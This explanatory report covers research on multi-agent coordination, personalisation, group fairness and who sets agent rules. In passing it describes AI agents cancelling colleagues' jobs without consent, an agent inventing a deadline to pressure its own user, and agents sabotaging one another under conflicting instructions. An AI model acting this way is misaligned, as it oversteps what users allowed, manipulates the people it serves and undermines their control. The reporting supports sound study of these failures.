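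In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested how well such dealings go when agents act for different people who share a scarce resource. They ran 77 simulated scenarios with up to five language models and compared three arrangements. In the first, a single agent called a coordinator receives everyone's requests. In the other two, each user has a separate agent. These agents can message one another in a communicating team but not in a silent team.

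### Four things to share

In the first environment, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight computing budget, measured in tokens, the units of text a language model produces. In one scenario, four researchers have jobs that need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. Nadia needs her results for a launch decision on Monday, while Rosa's can wait until Friday. Every agent can see all the jobs, but at the start only Rosa's agent knows that she can wait. The score is the value of the finished work as a percentage of the value of the best possible plan, and urgent jobs are worth more.

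The second environment is a merge queue, in which four programmers each want a fix included in a software release. Every fix has to pass tests on one or two shared machines, and there isn't time to test them all.

In the third, urgent patients phone a fully booked clinic. To fit one in, an agent has to take a routine patient's slot and then find that patient a new one. Each caller has a separate agent, so teams have 17 to 52 agents. In half the scenarios, the facts that make a case urgent are scattered across several calls. For example, a man who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks only to move next week's blood test. Later, his daughter phones another agent about her inhaler and mentions that he has just started an antibiotic. Together, the two calls show that he needs the test today.

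The last environment is a group food order or booking for up to 16 people, one of whom has made a request. In one scenario, a man with coeliac disease has asked his colleagues not to spend their shared budget on expensive gluten-free dishes for him. He is happy with two side dishes and wants the others to eat properly. The score is how often the final order or booking follows the request.

The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5. The teams in it could communicate.

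| What the users share | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, scattered facts | 84.6% | 70.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |
| Group order or booking | 88% | 44% | 75% | 37% |

In the clinic with scattered facts, the gap was widest for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. Its teams succeeded 56.9% of the time, compared with 92.6% for its coordinator. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, the teams reached 92.8% and the coordinator 96.8%, so most of the gap came from the teams failing to put the facts together.

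Silent teams did far worse on the computing budget (7% for Opus 5 and 2% for Sonnet 5) and rarely honoured the request in a group order. In the clinic, though, Opus 5's silent teams did better than its communicating teams, scoring 81.0% against 69.5% on the runs that both completed. Silent agents could still read one another's notes on patients, which explains how they managed without messages but not why messaging made the results worse.

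### Why the teams did worse

On the computing budget, many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share that ever acted fell from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol and from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5. Jobs started automatically, so when an agent did nothing, its user's jobs kept drawing on the budget whether or not they were urgent. Larger teams scored lower partly because fewer agents acted and those that did started later, but the drop in scores was most strongly associated with tokens spent on jobs that never finished.

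Other agents were too willing to cancel colleagues' jobs, which the rules let any agent do. Agents running on the GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max did so without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5's agents and never for Opus 5's. These counts rely on Sonnet 5, which also judged whether each job's owner had consented, and the researchers did not check its judgements against those of people.

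Coordinators nearly always put the more valuable of two fixes first in the merge queue, while teams did so for only 19% to 49% of the pairs they merged.

Missing information explains only some of the clinic's failures. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5's teams failed a patient whose facts were scattered, at least one agent had all the facts by the end of the run. Many of these patients got an appointment on a later day because the agent would not move a routine appointment. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a related weakness in groups of four agents that had to choose between two options when the facts favouring the better one were spread among them. Most models' groups chose correctly only 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

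Group orders often went wrong because an agent paid too early. The request had been sent to the agent that placed the order in 94% to 99% of completed orders, but it had reached that agent's working context in only 47% to 67%. The system delivered messages between an agent's turns, so an agent could check out while a message was waiting. Some of the gap therefore comes from the messaging system rather than the models' willingness to cooperate.

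### How evenly the results were spread

A group's total can hide who paid for it. Paliskara and colleagues measured evenness on the computing budget with the Jain index:

index = (sum of users' results)² ÷ (number of users × sum of squared results)

The index is 1 if everyone does equally well. With four users, it is 0.25 if only one gets any of what they wanted. If the four users get 80%, 40%, 40% and 0% of what they wanted, it is about 0.67. In the scenarios with four users, Opus 5 spread results more evenly than Sonnet 5 and the GPT models did.

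Evenness isn't always desirable. A team in which everyone achieves 10% gets a perfect index, and the best plan for the group is uneven because some jobs matter more. Splitting the budget equally would give each of the four people 25 million tokens, but Rosa's job needs 90 million. A higher total isn't always desirable either. Runs in which agents stopped colleagues' jobs without consent usually had higher total scores than other runs of the same scenario, but a user whose job disappeared overnight would have good reason to object.

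### What closed the gap

Paliskara and colleagues added a team lead, an agent that had no jobs of its own and directed the others, to the computing-budget teams. This raised scores by 13 to 57 percentage points, both when only the lead could change jobs and when it could only give advice. With an instruction to rank jobs strictly by value, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator. But the comparison favoured the lead, because it was told to put tokens where they would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares, while the coordinator was told to do its best for everyone.

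Appointing a lead is not enough by itself. In the hardest merge-queue scenario, adding a lead without guidance lowered the Opus 5 team's score from 65% to 38%. The score rose to 95% when the researchers told all the agents the release manager's order of priority and had the lead drop the last fix immediately. Opus 5 agents that knew the order did just as well without a lead (97%). Each of these results comes from only five runs. The coordinator, which had to work out the order for itself, scored 79%.

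In the clinic, teams outperformed coordinators once the teams' agents were told not to send urgent patients to any alternative to a same-day visit, to act on information about a patient even when it came from another caller, and to book before ending the call. Success across all 24 scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5's teams, compared with 84.3% for its coordinator, and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5's teams, compared with 74.2% for its coordinator. The coordinators never received these instructions, so the result doesn't show that teams would do better if both had them. The researchers had also screened the scenarios to make sure that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could reach 80%, which may have favoured coordinators in the original comparison.

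For group orders, the best single remedy was having the software block checkout until the agent had read its messages. When the researchers reran orders that Opus 5's teams had got wrong, this fixed 73.1% of them, compared with 47.4% for letting only a lead check out and 45.5% for simply trying again. Written house rules, tested on fresh runs, seemed to help less than blocking. They raised the share of honoured requests from 44% to 58%, still well below the coordinator's 88%, and agents kept changing other people's items without asking.

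### Agents for people with different values

The agents in *Worse Together* had different requests but not different value profiles. The researchers decided which jobs mattered most, and the users' messages made the order fairly clear. Rescoring the runs with different job values in the same order hardly changed how often the coordinator won. But when a leader and a medic disagree about the order, there is no agreed score to maximise, and a coordinator needs a rule for weighing their priorities. A coordinator also holds everyone's information and controls the shared resource, so any bias it has affects the whole team.

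Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Negotiate*, studied something closer to a conflict of values. They gave two copies of a language model opposing priorities, such as strict protocol and improvisation, and had them discuss a dilemma for up to seven rounds. In one dilemma, a therapist's client confesses to a crime for which someone else is in prison. One agent argues for confidentiality and the other for justice for the prisoner. After training, the model proposed that the therapist guide the client towards confessing voluntarily.

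Training raised the share of discussions that ended in agreement from about 91% to 97% and shortened discussions from about 2.3 rounds to 1.9. The researchers acknowledge that faster agreement may just mean one side gave in too early, and they did not measure how well the outcome served each side. Both agents also had instructions to promote a shared objective, which the agents of a real leader and medic might not have.

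An agreement can also fail to reflect what each side cares about. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* that negotiating agents worked out the other side's preferences accurately but did not reliably use them to get a better deal. The final terms depended heavily on the opening offers, and less on how much each side valued the things at stake. If the medic's agent opened by accepting no delay and the leader's by asking for ten minutes, those offers might shape the plan more than either person's priorities.

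People may not notice when their agent serves them badly. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents made 186 deals without consulting them. In two parallel test markets, the company randomly assigned people either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less, where the median price was $12. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices. Despite the price gap between the models, people rated their deals as equally fair.

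An agent that works for only one person can still put pressure on that person. In an example from *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), two agents divide firewood, food and water between their users. One invents a two-minute limit and tells its own user that it will finalise the deal unless the user objects in time.

Separate agents may also behave too much alike if they run on the same model. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) warned 50 GPT agents that others might follow a routing tip, and the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. In mixed groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's 44. Separate agents can also clash if their instructions conflict. When Anthropic gave three agents contradictory instructions about the same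 software, they sabotaged one another's work. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of these conflicts ended in a truce, but with two older models most ended by force or never ended.

### A shared agent that either side can refuse

A team can also share an agent without giving it the final decision. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) tested this with 344 people who negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web domain. In half the experiment, once a pair had agreed on a deal, GPT-4.1 interviewed each person in private and proposed a new one. The new deal replaced the original only if both people accepted it.

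It is safer to be honest once there is a deal to fall back on. A buyer with an urgent deadline will hide it while the price is still being negotiated, because the seller could ask for more. After a deal is reached, the buyer can admit the deadline, and the agent can look for terms that suit both sides. The agent left the price unchanged in 73 of 75 deals and mostly added terms about payment, timing and the transfer.

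Both people accepted the proposal in 65 of the 75 pairs (87%). Satisfaction with the final deal averaged 5.64 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.90 for pairs without such an agent, and fairness ratings also rose. Some of this improvement may come from the extra attention of being interviewed, which the other pairs didn't receive. No one checked whether the added terms had any practical value.

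Yang and Nyarko also cite an experiment by Zhu and colleagues in which more than 200 people preferred an AI adviser that left them in control, although they got better results when an agent negotiated for them. The shared agent falls between the adviser and the negotiating agent because it does the searching but leaves the decision to people.

A rescue crew could hold private interviews between missions, though not outside a damaged building. The leader and medic would each tell the agent what they could not accept, and the agent would propose a standing rule for when to wait for the drone. If either refused, the old rule would stay, so neither would have to accept a rule they liked less. But if the old rule already suited the leader, he or she could keep it by saying no.

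## Which user groups get a worse agent?

A crew can bargain with its own agent, but a manufacturer may ship one agent to thousands of crews. That agent can suit most crews well and a minority badly, and an average score won't show the difference. This can happen because the default profile fits only the majority, or because the agent learns some people's priorities less accurately than others'. The agent may also guess a person's priorities from their age, sex or nationality, and so treat them as typical of a group they may not resemble. More data about users can make up for a poor default, but purely demographic data make stereotyping more likely.

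### A default that suits most people

The reconnaissance agent shows how a default can fail a minority. In the earlier worked example, meeting an attacker unprotected costs 10 units of health, and using the armoured vehicle costs 10 units of time. Under the reward rule that Bhat and colleagues used, a person with health weight w therefore wants the vehicle whenever

chance of a threat > (1 − w) ÷ w

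Someone with a weight of 0.8 wants the vehicle whenever the threat is above 25%. For someone with a weight of 0.3, the threshold is 2.33, and this person never wants the vehicle because no probability can exceed 1.

Suppose 80% of users have a weight of 0.8, the other 20% have a weight of 0.3, and threats are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The table shows how often each group would agree with the agent's advice.

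| Agent's health weight | Advises the vehicle above | Majority agrees | Minority agrees | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 for everyone (the mean) | 43% | 82% | 43% | 74% |
| 0.8 for everyone (best average) | 25% | 100% | 25% | 85% |
| 0.615 for everyone (best for the worse-off group) | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Each user's own weight | 25% or never | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Each user's own weight, but 30% of the minority mistaken for the majority | 25% or never | 100% | 77.5% | 95.5% |

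With the mean as the default, the majority disagrees with the agent only about threats between 25% and 43%, while the minority disagrees about everything above 43%. Raising the agent's threshold by one percentage point gains a point of agreement from the minority but loses one from a majority four times as large, so a designer who wanted the highest average agreement would ignore the minority altogether.

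If 100 users each search 100 buildings, moving the default from 0.8 to the compromise of 0.615 gains 750 agreements among the minority but loses 3,000 among the majority. Some designers would accept that trade-off and others would not, but they can't discuss it if they see only the average. A worst-group measure, which scores how well the system serves the group it serves least well, would show them the minority's 25% agreement alongside the 85% average.

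The choice of default also depends on what the designer measures. Measuring agreement gives the same weight to a near tie and a serious disagreement. If the designer instead measures how much reward each person loses, judged by their own weights, the mean of 0.7 gives the smallest average loss, and a default of about 0.57 makes the two groups' losses equal. Both results assume that units of reward can be compared between people, which is as doubtful here as it was for the crew's scores.

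A default can also work poorly for people who were missing from the data it was based on. For example, the informed prior from the reconnaissance studies might work poorly for some people in a more varied group.

### Training a shared model for its worst-served group

*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) looks for a better compromise between groups when training a language model. For each survey question, the model predicts how people's answers divide among the options, and each group scores how close this single prediction comes to its own members' answers. The groups are countries in one dataset and, in the other, overlapping sections of the US public, such as Protestants or people in the South. The training is federated, meaning each group keeps its survey data and sends back only scores.

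The system has to combine those scores into one signal. Averaging them lets a badly served group stay badly served as long as the others do well. Using only the lowest score protects that group but throws away what the others could contribute. APPA keeps a running record of each group's scores and gives more weight to the groups that are behind:

weight of a group ∝ exp((1 − its running score) ÷ 0.1)

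If two groups have running scores of 0.8 and 0.7, their weights are 27% and 73%. The system multiplies the groups' latest scores by these weights before combining them, and it returns to a plain average once the scores are nearly equal.

APPA raised the worst group's score by up to 28% compared with averaging. On the data from different countries, Gemma 2 2B averaged 0.861, where 1 is perfect, and scored 0.843 for its worst-served country. But with the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, using only the lowest score produced a higher average than APPA on the US data (0.823 against 0.780). When Llama 3.2 3B ranked the options for US groups, using only the lowest score also served the worst group slightly better (0.294 against 0.285), though its average was much lower (0.434 against 0.499).

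These are scores for predicting multiple-choice answers, and the targets came from another model's estimates of each group's answers. A single prediction can also be close to several groups' answers only if those answers overlap. The two groups in the reconnaissance example overlap so little that no shared default can agree with both more than 62.5% of the time, however a designer weights them.

### Who pays for mistakes in matching

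Matching each user individually would remove that limit, and the fourth row of the table shows how much the minority could gain. The last row shows how mistakes reduce that gain. If the agent mistakes a minority user for a member of the majority, that user agrees with it 25% of the time, the same as under the 0.8 default. If it makes this mistake with 30% of the minority, the group's average agreement falls to 77.5%. If it makes the mistake with half of them, the average is 62.5%, no better than under the compromise default.

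Even the 77.5% is misleading, because it combines people who always agree with the agent and people who seldom do. A worst-group measure would miss the people who seldom agree if the designer reported only the two groups' averages.

Minority users are also more likely to get a worse agent. When an agent has little evidence about someone, it does best on average by assuming the more common profile, which can be wrong only for people with a less common one.

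*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) found a large difference of this kind in reward models that had to predict which of two replies a user would prefer. It defined minority users by how unusual their preferences were, not by their demographics. In the Personal-LLM dataset, the minority was the 15% of users whose preferences had the least support in the population. In the DSP dataset, it was the users with any of three types of preference, each held by 5% of users.

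| Training method | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, without personalisation | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| Personalised (P-RLHF) | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Extra weight on minority data | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| Further training on minority data alone | 86.7% | 74.5% | 82.7% | 49.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

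Guessing would be right half the time, so the standard model's 31.5% suggests it kept predicting the majority's choice for people who wanted the opposite. Personalisation didn't reliably help. P-RLHF, which learns a representation of each user, did much better than standard training, but two other personalised methods did worse for the Personal-LLM minority (50.3% and 34.0%). Zhao and colleagues explain that training adds up errors over the whole dataset, so common preferences influence the model more often and more consistently than rare ones, even when the model has information about who the user is.

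Their remedy starts by training a model on everyone's data, which makes it good at majority preferences. They then train copies of it further on minority data, which makes the copies good at minority preferences but bad at the majority's. Finally, they train a single model to imitate whichever of these models suits the user in each example, including how strongly it favors one reply over the other. The finished model uses a person's identity and history but doesn't need a label for their group.

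The aim is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one group better off and none worse off. PAFO achieved this compared with P-RLHF on both datasets. Giving minority data extra weight instead lowered the DSP majority's score by two points but improved results for both groups on Personal-LLM, so even this simpler method does not always involve a trade-off. PAFO kept only about a third of the specialists' gains for minorities, and a 16-point gap remained on Personal-LLM.

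Even an accurate reward model can put some users at a disadvantage in the next stage, when the language model learns from its scores. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, point out that some preferences are simply harder to satisfy. If replies usually score 0.8 with one group and 0.3 with another, a score of 0.5 is poor for the first group and good for the second. They therefore judge each reply against the record of people with similar preferences:

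adjusted score = (score − the group's usual score) ÷ the usual spread of the group's scores

This raised accuracy from 63.8% to 65.8% in a test of predicting which of four films a user watched next. Those figures are averages over all users, so they don't show whether the gain went to people with rare tastes.

### When a gap narrows on one measure and widens on another

In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained seven open models on survey answers from 2,012 people in Singapore. They prompted each model to answer as a typical member of a group, such as Chinese Buddhists, and treated the group's most common answer as correct. They trained the models on 50 groups, then tested them on 48 new groups that combined the same characteristics differently.

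Average accuracy on the new groups rose from 45.0% to 62.4%, above the 57.4% that GPT-4.1 scored without the training. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups, as a share of the best group's accuracy, shrank from 24% to 18%. But the corresponding gap in the size of the errors grew from 28% to about 34%.

Part of the reason is that the gap is measured relative to the largest error. Among groups defined by age and ethnicity, the largest average error fell from 0.313 to 0.215 of the answer scale, and the smallest fell from 0.232 to 0.145. The difference between them narrowed slightly, from 0.081 to 0.070, but it grew from 26% to 33% of the largest error, because the largest error shrank proportionally more. A designer could truthfully report either trend, so publishing each group's score is safer.

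Before training, the models were better at answering as young, male, Chinese or Christian Singaporeans than as Malay, Indian or older ones. Accuracy for Malays aged 55 to 64 was the second lowest of the 13 groups defined by age and ethnicity, and it rose the least, from 39.7% to 55.2%. Accuracy for Indian Hindus also started low but rose from 44.3% to 66.9%, almost level with Chinese Protestants at 67.0%. The gains were unequal even though the researchers had balanced the training data across groups.

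A system can even get worse for one group of users while improving on average. In *Beyond a Global Norm*, Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues (2026) compared seven ways of adapting a model's language to what each user finds offensive, without retraining the model. They used each person's ratings of earlier replies to infer that person's sensitivity to six kinds of toxic language, such as insults and threats. They then measured how much the toxicity of a new reply differed from that of the reply the person had liked best.

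All seven methods reduced this error on average, by 28% to 47%, but the benefits differed by race and age. Adding instructions and examples to the prompt worked well for white and mixed-race users, while steering the model's choice of words as it wrote worked well for Asian and Hispanic users. Having another model rewrite the user's prompt reduced the average error by 28% but increased it for mixed-race users. The test used only 200 prompts, so the results for small groups are uncertain.

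Adding instructions and examples gave the best average result, cutting the error by 47%, but it barely personalised the model's language. The improvements matched the kinds of language that bothered a particular user no more often than chance. The method mostly made the language milder for everyone, which can help the average user but fail someone who wants frank discussion of a difficult subject.

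The profiles are open to question. A person's sensitivity score is the average toxicity of the replies they rated, with more weight on the ones they disliked. If two people dislike all their replies equally, the one who saw more insults gets a higher score for sensitivity to insults. Diaconescu and colleagues acknowledge that the profiles may reflect what people saw, or the toxicity classifier's biases, as much as what they mind.

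One way to check for unequal treatment is to change only one characteristic of the user. *Pareto-Guided Teacher Alignment for Fair Personalized Text Generation* (Islam, 2026) tested persuasive messages about climate change and vaccination, using pairs of prompts that differed only in the reader's age or gender. It compared the messages' persuasive pressure, formality, emotion and vocabulary, and how well they suited the reader.

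No training method reduced every difference. One method cut the gap in formality between messages for men and women from 0.071 to 0.007 on climate change, but increased it from 0.035 to 0.045 on vaccination. The designer of a rescue agent could run a similar test by comparing the agent's advice to two crew leaders who have the same stated priorities but different ages. A difference would be hard to defend, because the agent would already have each leader's priorities.

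### When a profile becomes a stereotype

If an agent doesn't know what someone wants, guessing from their demographics may seem better than nothing. Some models do this without being told to. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes how language models infer a user's background from hints in a prompt, such as a name, and adjust their replies accordingly.

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, tested what happens when the model receives demographic details openly. They had seven models predict how each of 1,000 World Values Survey respondents answered 55 questions. The models received no information about the person, a profile with details such as age, education and occupation, or a conversation in which the person asked for advice on careers or investments. GPT-5 had simulated these conversations from the survey profiles.

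The profile improved accuracy for five of the seven models. To see what it did to individuals, the researchers compared two distances:

- how far the model's answers for a person were from the typical answers of the person's group
- how far the person's own answers were from those same typical answers

If the model's answers are closer to the group's typical answers than the person's own are, the model has made the person look more typical than they are. This happened 80.8% of the time for GPT-5.1 with a profile, compared with about 50% when another real member of the group was substituted for the model.

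A high rate is partly unavoidable. If an agent knows only someone's age, education and occupation, its best guess is usually the answer that similar people tend to give, which will be more typical of the group than most members' own answers. A model that always gave the group's typical answers would score close to 100% on this measure. The finding therefore partly reflects how little demographics reveal about a person, which Poole and Jahanbakhsh also found. But better accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-7B moved 69.4% of people towards their groups while its accuracy fell.

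When GPT-5.1 was given a conversation instead of a profile, its rate dropped to 32.4%, and the other six models' rates fell too. Zhong and colleagues also tested four of the models on 80 real conversations, and three gave answers that were clearly less typical of the user's group. However, a model that stereotypes people less doesn't necessarily predict their answers better. The correlation between GPT-5.1's predictions and people's real answers was 0.61 with a profile, 0.58 with no information, and only 0.54 to 0.57 with a conversation.

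*Personalization Without Stereotyping* (Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for when adaptation is acceptable. An agent may use a user's age or gender only if the user asks it to. For example, it may use gender when a user asks for a razor suited to them, but if a question has nothing to do with gender, an answer that changes with the speaker's voice is a stereotype.

The researchers applied this test to eight models that take spoken questions. Most could often tell a speaker's age or gender from the voice, but failed to adapt when the user asked them to. Stating the age or gender in writing helped them adapt but also made them stereotype more, particularly about women and older people. Much of this persisted when the researchers replaced the recording with a transcript, which indicates that it came from the underlying language models.

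Waiting for a request protects people from unwanted assumptions, but users then have to know what to ask for. A child who asks how vaccines work would get an adult's explanation unless they thought to request a simpler one. The researchers treat children as a group with distinct needs but decline to do the same for older people, because any list of what older people need would rest on assumptions about their abilities.

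A guess about a group also does less damage when a single clear choice by the user can overturn it. Suppose the reconnaissance agent believes, from a user's age alone, that there is a 90% chance the user's health weight is 0.8 and a 10% chance it is 0.3. It advises using the vehicle for a 70% threat, but the user goes straight in. With the figures from the earlier worked example, the probability of the lower weight rises to about 81%. If the agent had started out 99% sure of the higher weight, the same refusal would raise the probability of the lower one only to 27%, and the agent would go on treating the user as cautious.

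People who are unusual for their group have to refuse bad advice before they get good advice, while typical members get good advice from the start. An agent could spread that burden more evenly by asking everyone the same few questions at the beginning.

Group labels remain useful for checking results even when the agent should not use them. Tan and colleagues needed to know who was older and Malay to discover that their models served older Malays badly. They also warn against treating a group's most common answer as the view of everyone in it, which can silence people who disagree with the rest of their group. An agent could score perfectly on their measure and still be wrong about most of a group's members if fewer than half of them gave the most common answer.

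### What equal treatment could mean

Giving everyone the same agent is the simplest form of equal treatment. It requires no personal data, and nobody has to wonder whether a colleague is getting different advice because of their age. But with the 0.8 default, that agent always agrees with four users in five and agrees with the fifth a quarter of the time.

Matching every group equally well is a poor goal by itself, because an agent that gave advice by tossing a coin would agree with every group half the time. Judging an agent by the group it matches worst avoids this problem, since the coin-tossing agent would score 50% and the compromise default scores 62.5% for both groups. Equal effort doesn't guarantee equal matching, because the best method that Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested still worked worst for people who prized power over others.

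Accurate individual matching would meet Zhao and colleagues' standard that no group may lose. But when a company has to choose one default, the standard protects whichever group the company favoured first. It would forbid a move from the 0.8 default to 0.615 because the majority would lose, and the reverse move because the minority would.

Equally good outcomes are a separate goal, because users with perfectly matched agents can still have different outcomes. Suppose every user has such an agent and searches 40 buildings, as in the reconnaissance game, with threats still ranging evenly from 0 to 1. Users with a health weight of 0.3 never take the vehicle, so on average they meet 20 attackers unprotected and lose 100 points of health. Users with a weight of 0.8 meet about one attacker unprotected and lose about six points, but they spend seven and a half minutes deploying the vehicle.

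Both groups received the advice they would have chosen for themselves. If the first group freely accepts more danger to save time, the difference in injuries may be fair. But some people might hurry because a supervisor penalises delay, and an agent that learned from their choices would record their hurry as low concern for their own health. It would then advise them to go in unprotected even when the supervisor was away.

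## Who should choose the profile, and what should stay fixed?

A supervisor can change what an agent learns by penalising delay, but may also choose its settings directly. Suppose the rescue service inspects damaged buildings once everyone is out, and its manager wants to fit in more inspections each day. As in the first example, a technician who walks straight in has a 5% risk of injury, and a ten-minute drone flight cuts this to 1%. The manager sets the agent to accept only one minute of delay per percentage point of risk removed, so the agent recommends going in without the drone flight.

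Over 100 inspections, this setting saves the manager about 17 hours and leads to about four more injuries among technicians. A technician who would accept a five-minute delay to lower the risk of injury by one percentage point would want the drone every time, but technicians rarely buy the agent or control its settings.

The case is harder if someone is trapped inside. The ten minutes then matter to that person too, and a rescuer might accept the higher risk. Any fixed limit on risk would have to account for who benefits from the speed.

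### What the developers' rules leave open

The company that trains the underlying model makes the first choices. OpenAI publishes its choices in the Model Spec, a rulebook for how its models should behave. In October 2026 it reorganised the Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules are still defaults, which users and developers (the companies that build products on OpenAI's models) can change.

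OpenAI's Model Spec assigns each instruction a level of authority. The table follows the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025). *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares that version with the newer one and finds the hierarchy essentially unchanged.

| Level | Where the instructions come from | What can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec | Nothing |
| System | OpenAI | Root rules |
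| Developer | The company that builds the product | Root and system rules |
| User | The person using the product, or defaults in the Spec | Any higher level; for defaults, also an explicit request |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Spec | Any higher level, or a hint from the context |

A request to talk like a pirate, for example, is enough to override the guideline against swearing.

If the manager's setting is part of the developer's instructions and the technician, as a user, asks for the drone to go first, the manager's setting takes precedence unless a root or system rule forbids it. In 2025, OpenAI described root rules as mostly prohibitions, including on behaviour that could cause direct physical harm. Mowshowitz criticises the new version for emphasising physical harm less in that description, although most of the key elements remain. Under either wording, advising someone to accept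 a 5% risk instead of 1% probably would not count as forbidden harm, since rescue work always involves some risk. The rules therefore leave someone else to decide how much delay is acceptable for a given reduction in risk.

Anthropic's equivalent is the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. Anthropic names three kinds of principal: itself, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users. According to The Decoder, the only rigid rules are a few "hard constraints", such as never giving meaningful help with a biological weapons attack. Elsewhere, Claude has to use judgement. Under the constitution, operators may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn it against users' basic interests, so Claude should still give users basic safety information when a life is at risk, whatever the operator has told it.

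The case for letting developers decide is that one company can set the same minimum protections in thousands of workplaces and test whether its models respect them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that smarter models won't make written rules unnecessary, because intelligence alone doesn't determine which trade-offs to make. Published rules also help outsiders tell whether a behaviour is deliberate or a mistake.

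But developers have interests of their own. One of the Spec's stated goals in 2025 was to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. The legal scholar Yuval Shany credits Anthropic with openly stating that its own interests generally take precedence over those of users and operators, according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. Developers also know little about any particular workplace and can change the rules without asking the people who work there. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record another revision of the Spec in August 2026, only ten weeks before the October one.

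### The employer

An employer knows the job and is usually responsible for the results. It can also give everyone's agent the same profile, which matters when a team has to follow one plan. A hospital may reasonably require an agent to check every dose twice, even if the pharmacist working with it finds this tedious.

The inspections show the risk of this arrangement, because the person who sets the profile doesn't bear the consequences. OpenAI gives developers broad latitude partly because it expects developers who restrict users too much to be less competitive in an open market. That may hold for a shop's chatbot, since a dissatisfied customer can go to another shop, but a technician who dislikes the employer's agent may have to change jobs to avoid it.

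Protections for users may not help the technician either. If the technician asks the agent for advice, Anthropic's rule about users' basic interests bars the manager from having the agent conceal a serious danger. But if only the manager uses the agent and then passes on its plan, the technician isn't a principal. Under the constitution, Claude should consider the wellbeing of people who aren't its principals, but it doesn't have to represent their side.

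### The individual user, within limits

Letting users choose their profile respects their right to run their own lives, and they can correct errors that nobody else would recognize. The October 2026 Model Spec has new guidance on how far an agent should go in guessing what users want. In an example Mowshowitz quotes from it, a user might later regret sending an angry email. The model can say so, but shouldn't act as if the user had already made the decision it predicts they would eventually make. Similarly, an agent that has learned that a crew leader is usually cautious should mention this when the leader wants to hurry, and then let the leader decide.

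In *The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models…* (2024), Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues argue for limits on personalisation. They accept that it could make models more useful and stop a few developers from imposing their values on everyone. But without limits, it could lead to large-scale profiling, loss of privacy, reinforced prejudice and exploitation of vulnerable people. An earlier version of their work proposed three layers, in which the law would set restrictions that nobody could remove, organisations would add their own, and users would adapt the model within those limits.

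OpenAI sets a narrower limit for its own products, such as ChatGPT. Personalisation may change only guideline-level behaviour, such as tone. Truthfulness and objectivity are user-level defaults, so they should not change to match what the model infers a user likes to hear. OpenAI encourages other companies that use its models to follow the same rule, but doesn't require it.

One objection to fixed limits is that they also express someone's values, so they return power to the developers whose influence personalisation was meant to reduce. Limits can also be paternalistic. If a climber wants blunt advice about a dangerous route, an agent that keeps steering the conversation towards safer hobbies does not respect the climber's values. Both objections are strongest where only the user bears the risk. They don't justify letting the manager decide how much risk the technician takes, because the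 manager's choice would put someone else at risk.

### A public process

Letting the public choose would give a say to people who neither build nor buy the agent. OpenAI tried a version of this in *Collective alignment: public input on our Model Spec* (2025). More than 1,000 people from around the world ranked possible replies to value-laden questions, and OpenAI compared their rankings with what the Spec implied. The participants largely agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI changed some of the Spec's wording where they did not. OpenAI also asked for public comments on the October 2026 version, as Constantin notes.

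In both cases, OpenAI chose the questions and decided which suggestions to adopt. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) gave the public more control. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles and voted on them, and the researchers, several of them at Anthropic, trained a model on the result. Only about half of the public's ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution at the time, so the principles depended substantially on who wrote them.

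The general public may still know little about the people most affected. If one person in 1,000 works in rescue, a sample of 1,000 will include about one rescuer. The others might vote for faster inspections without knowing what an inspection involves.

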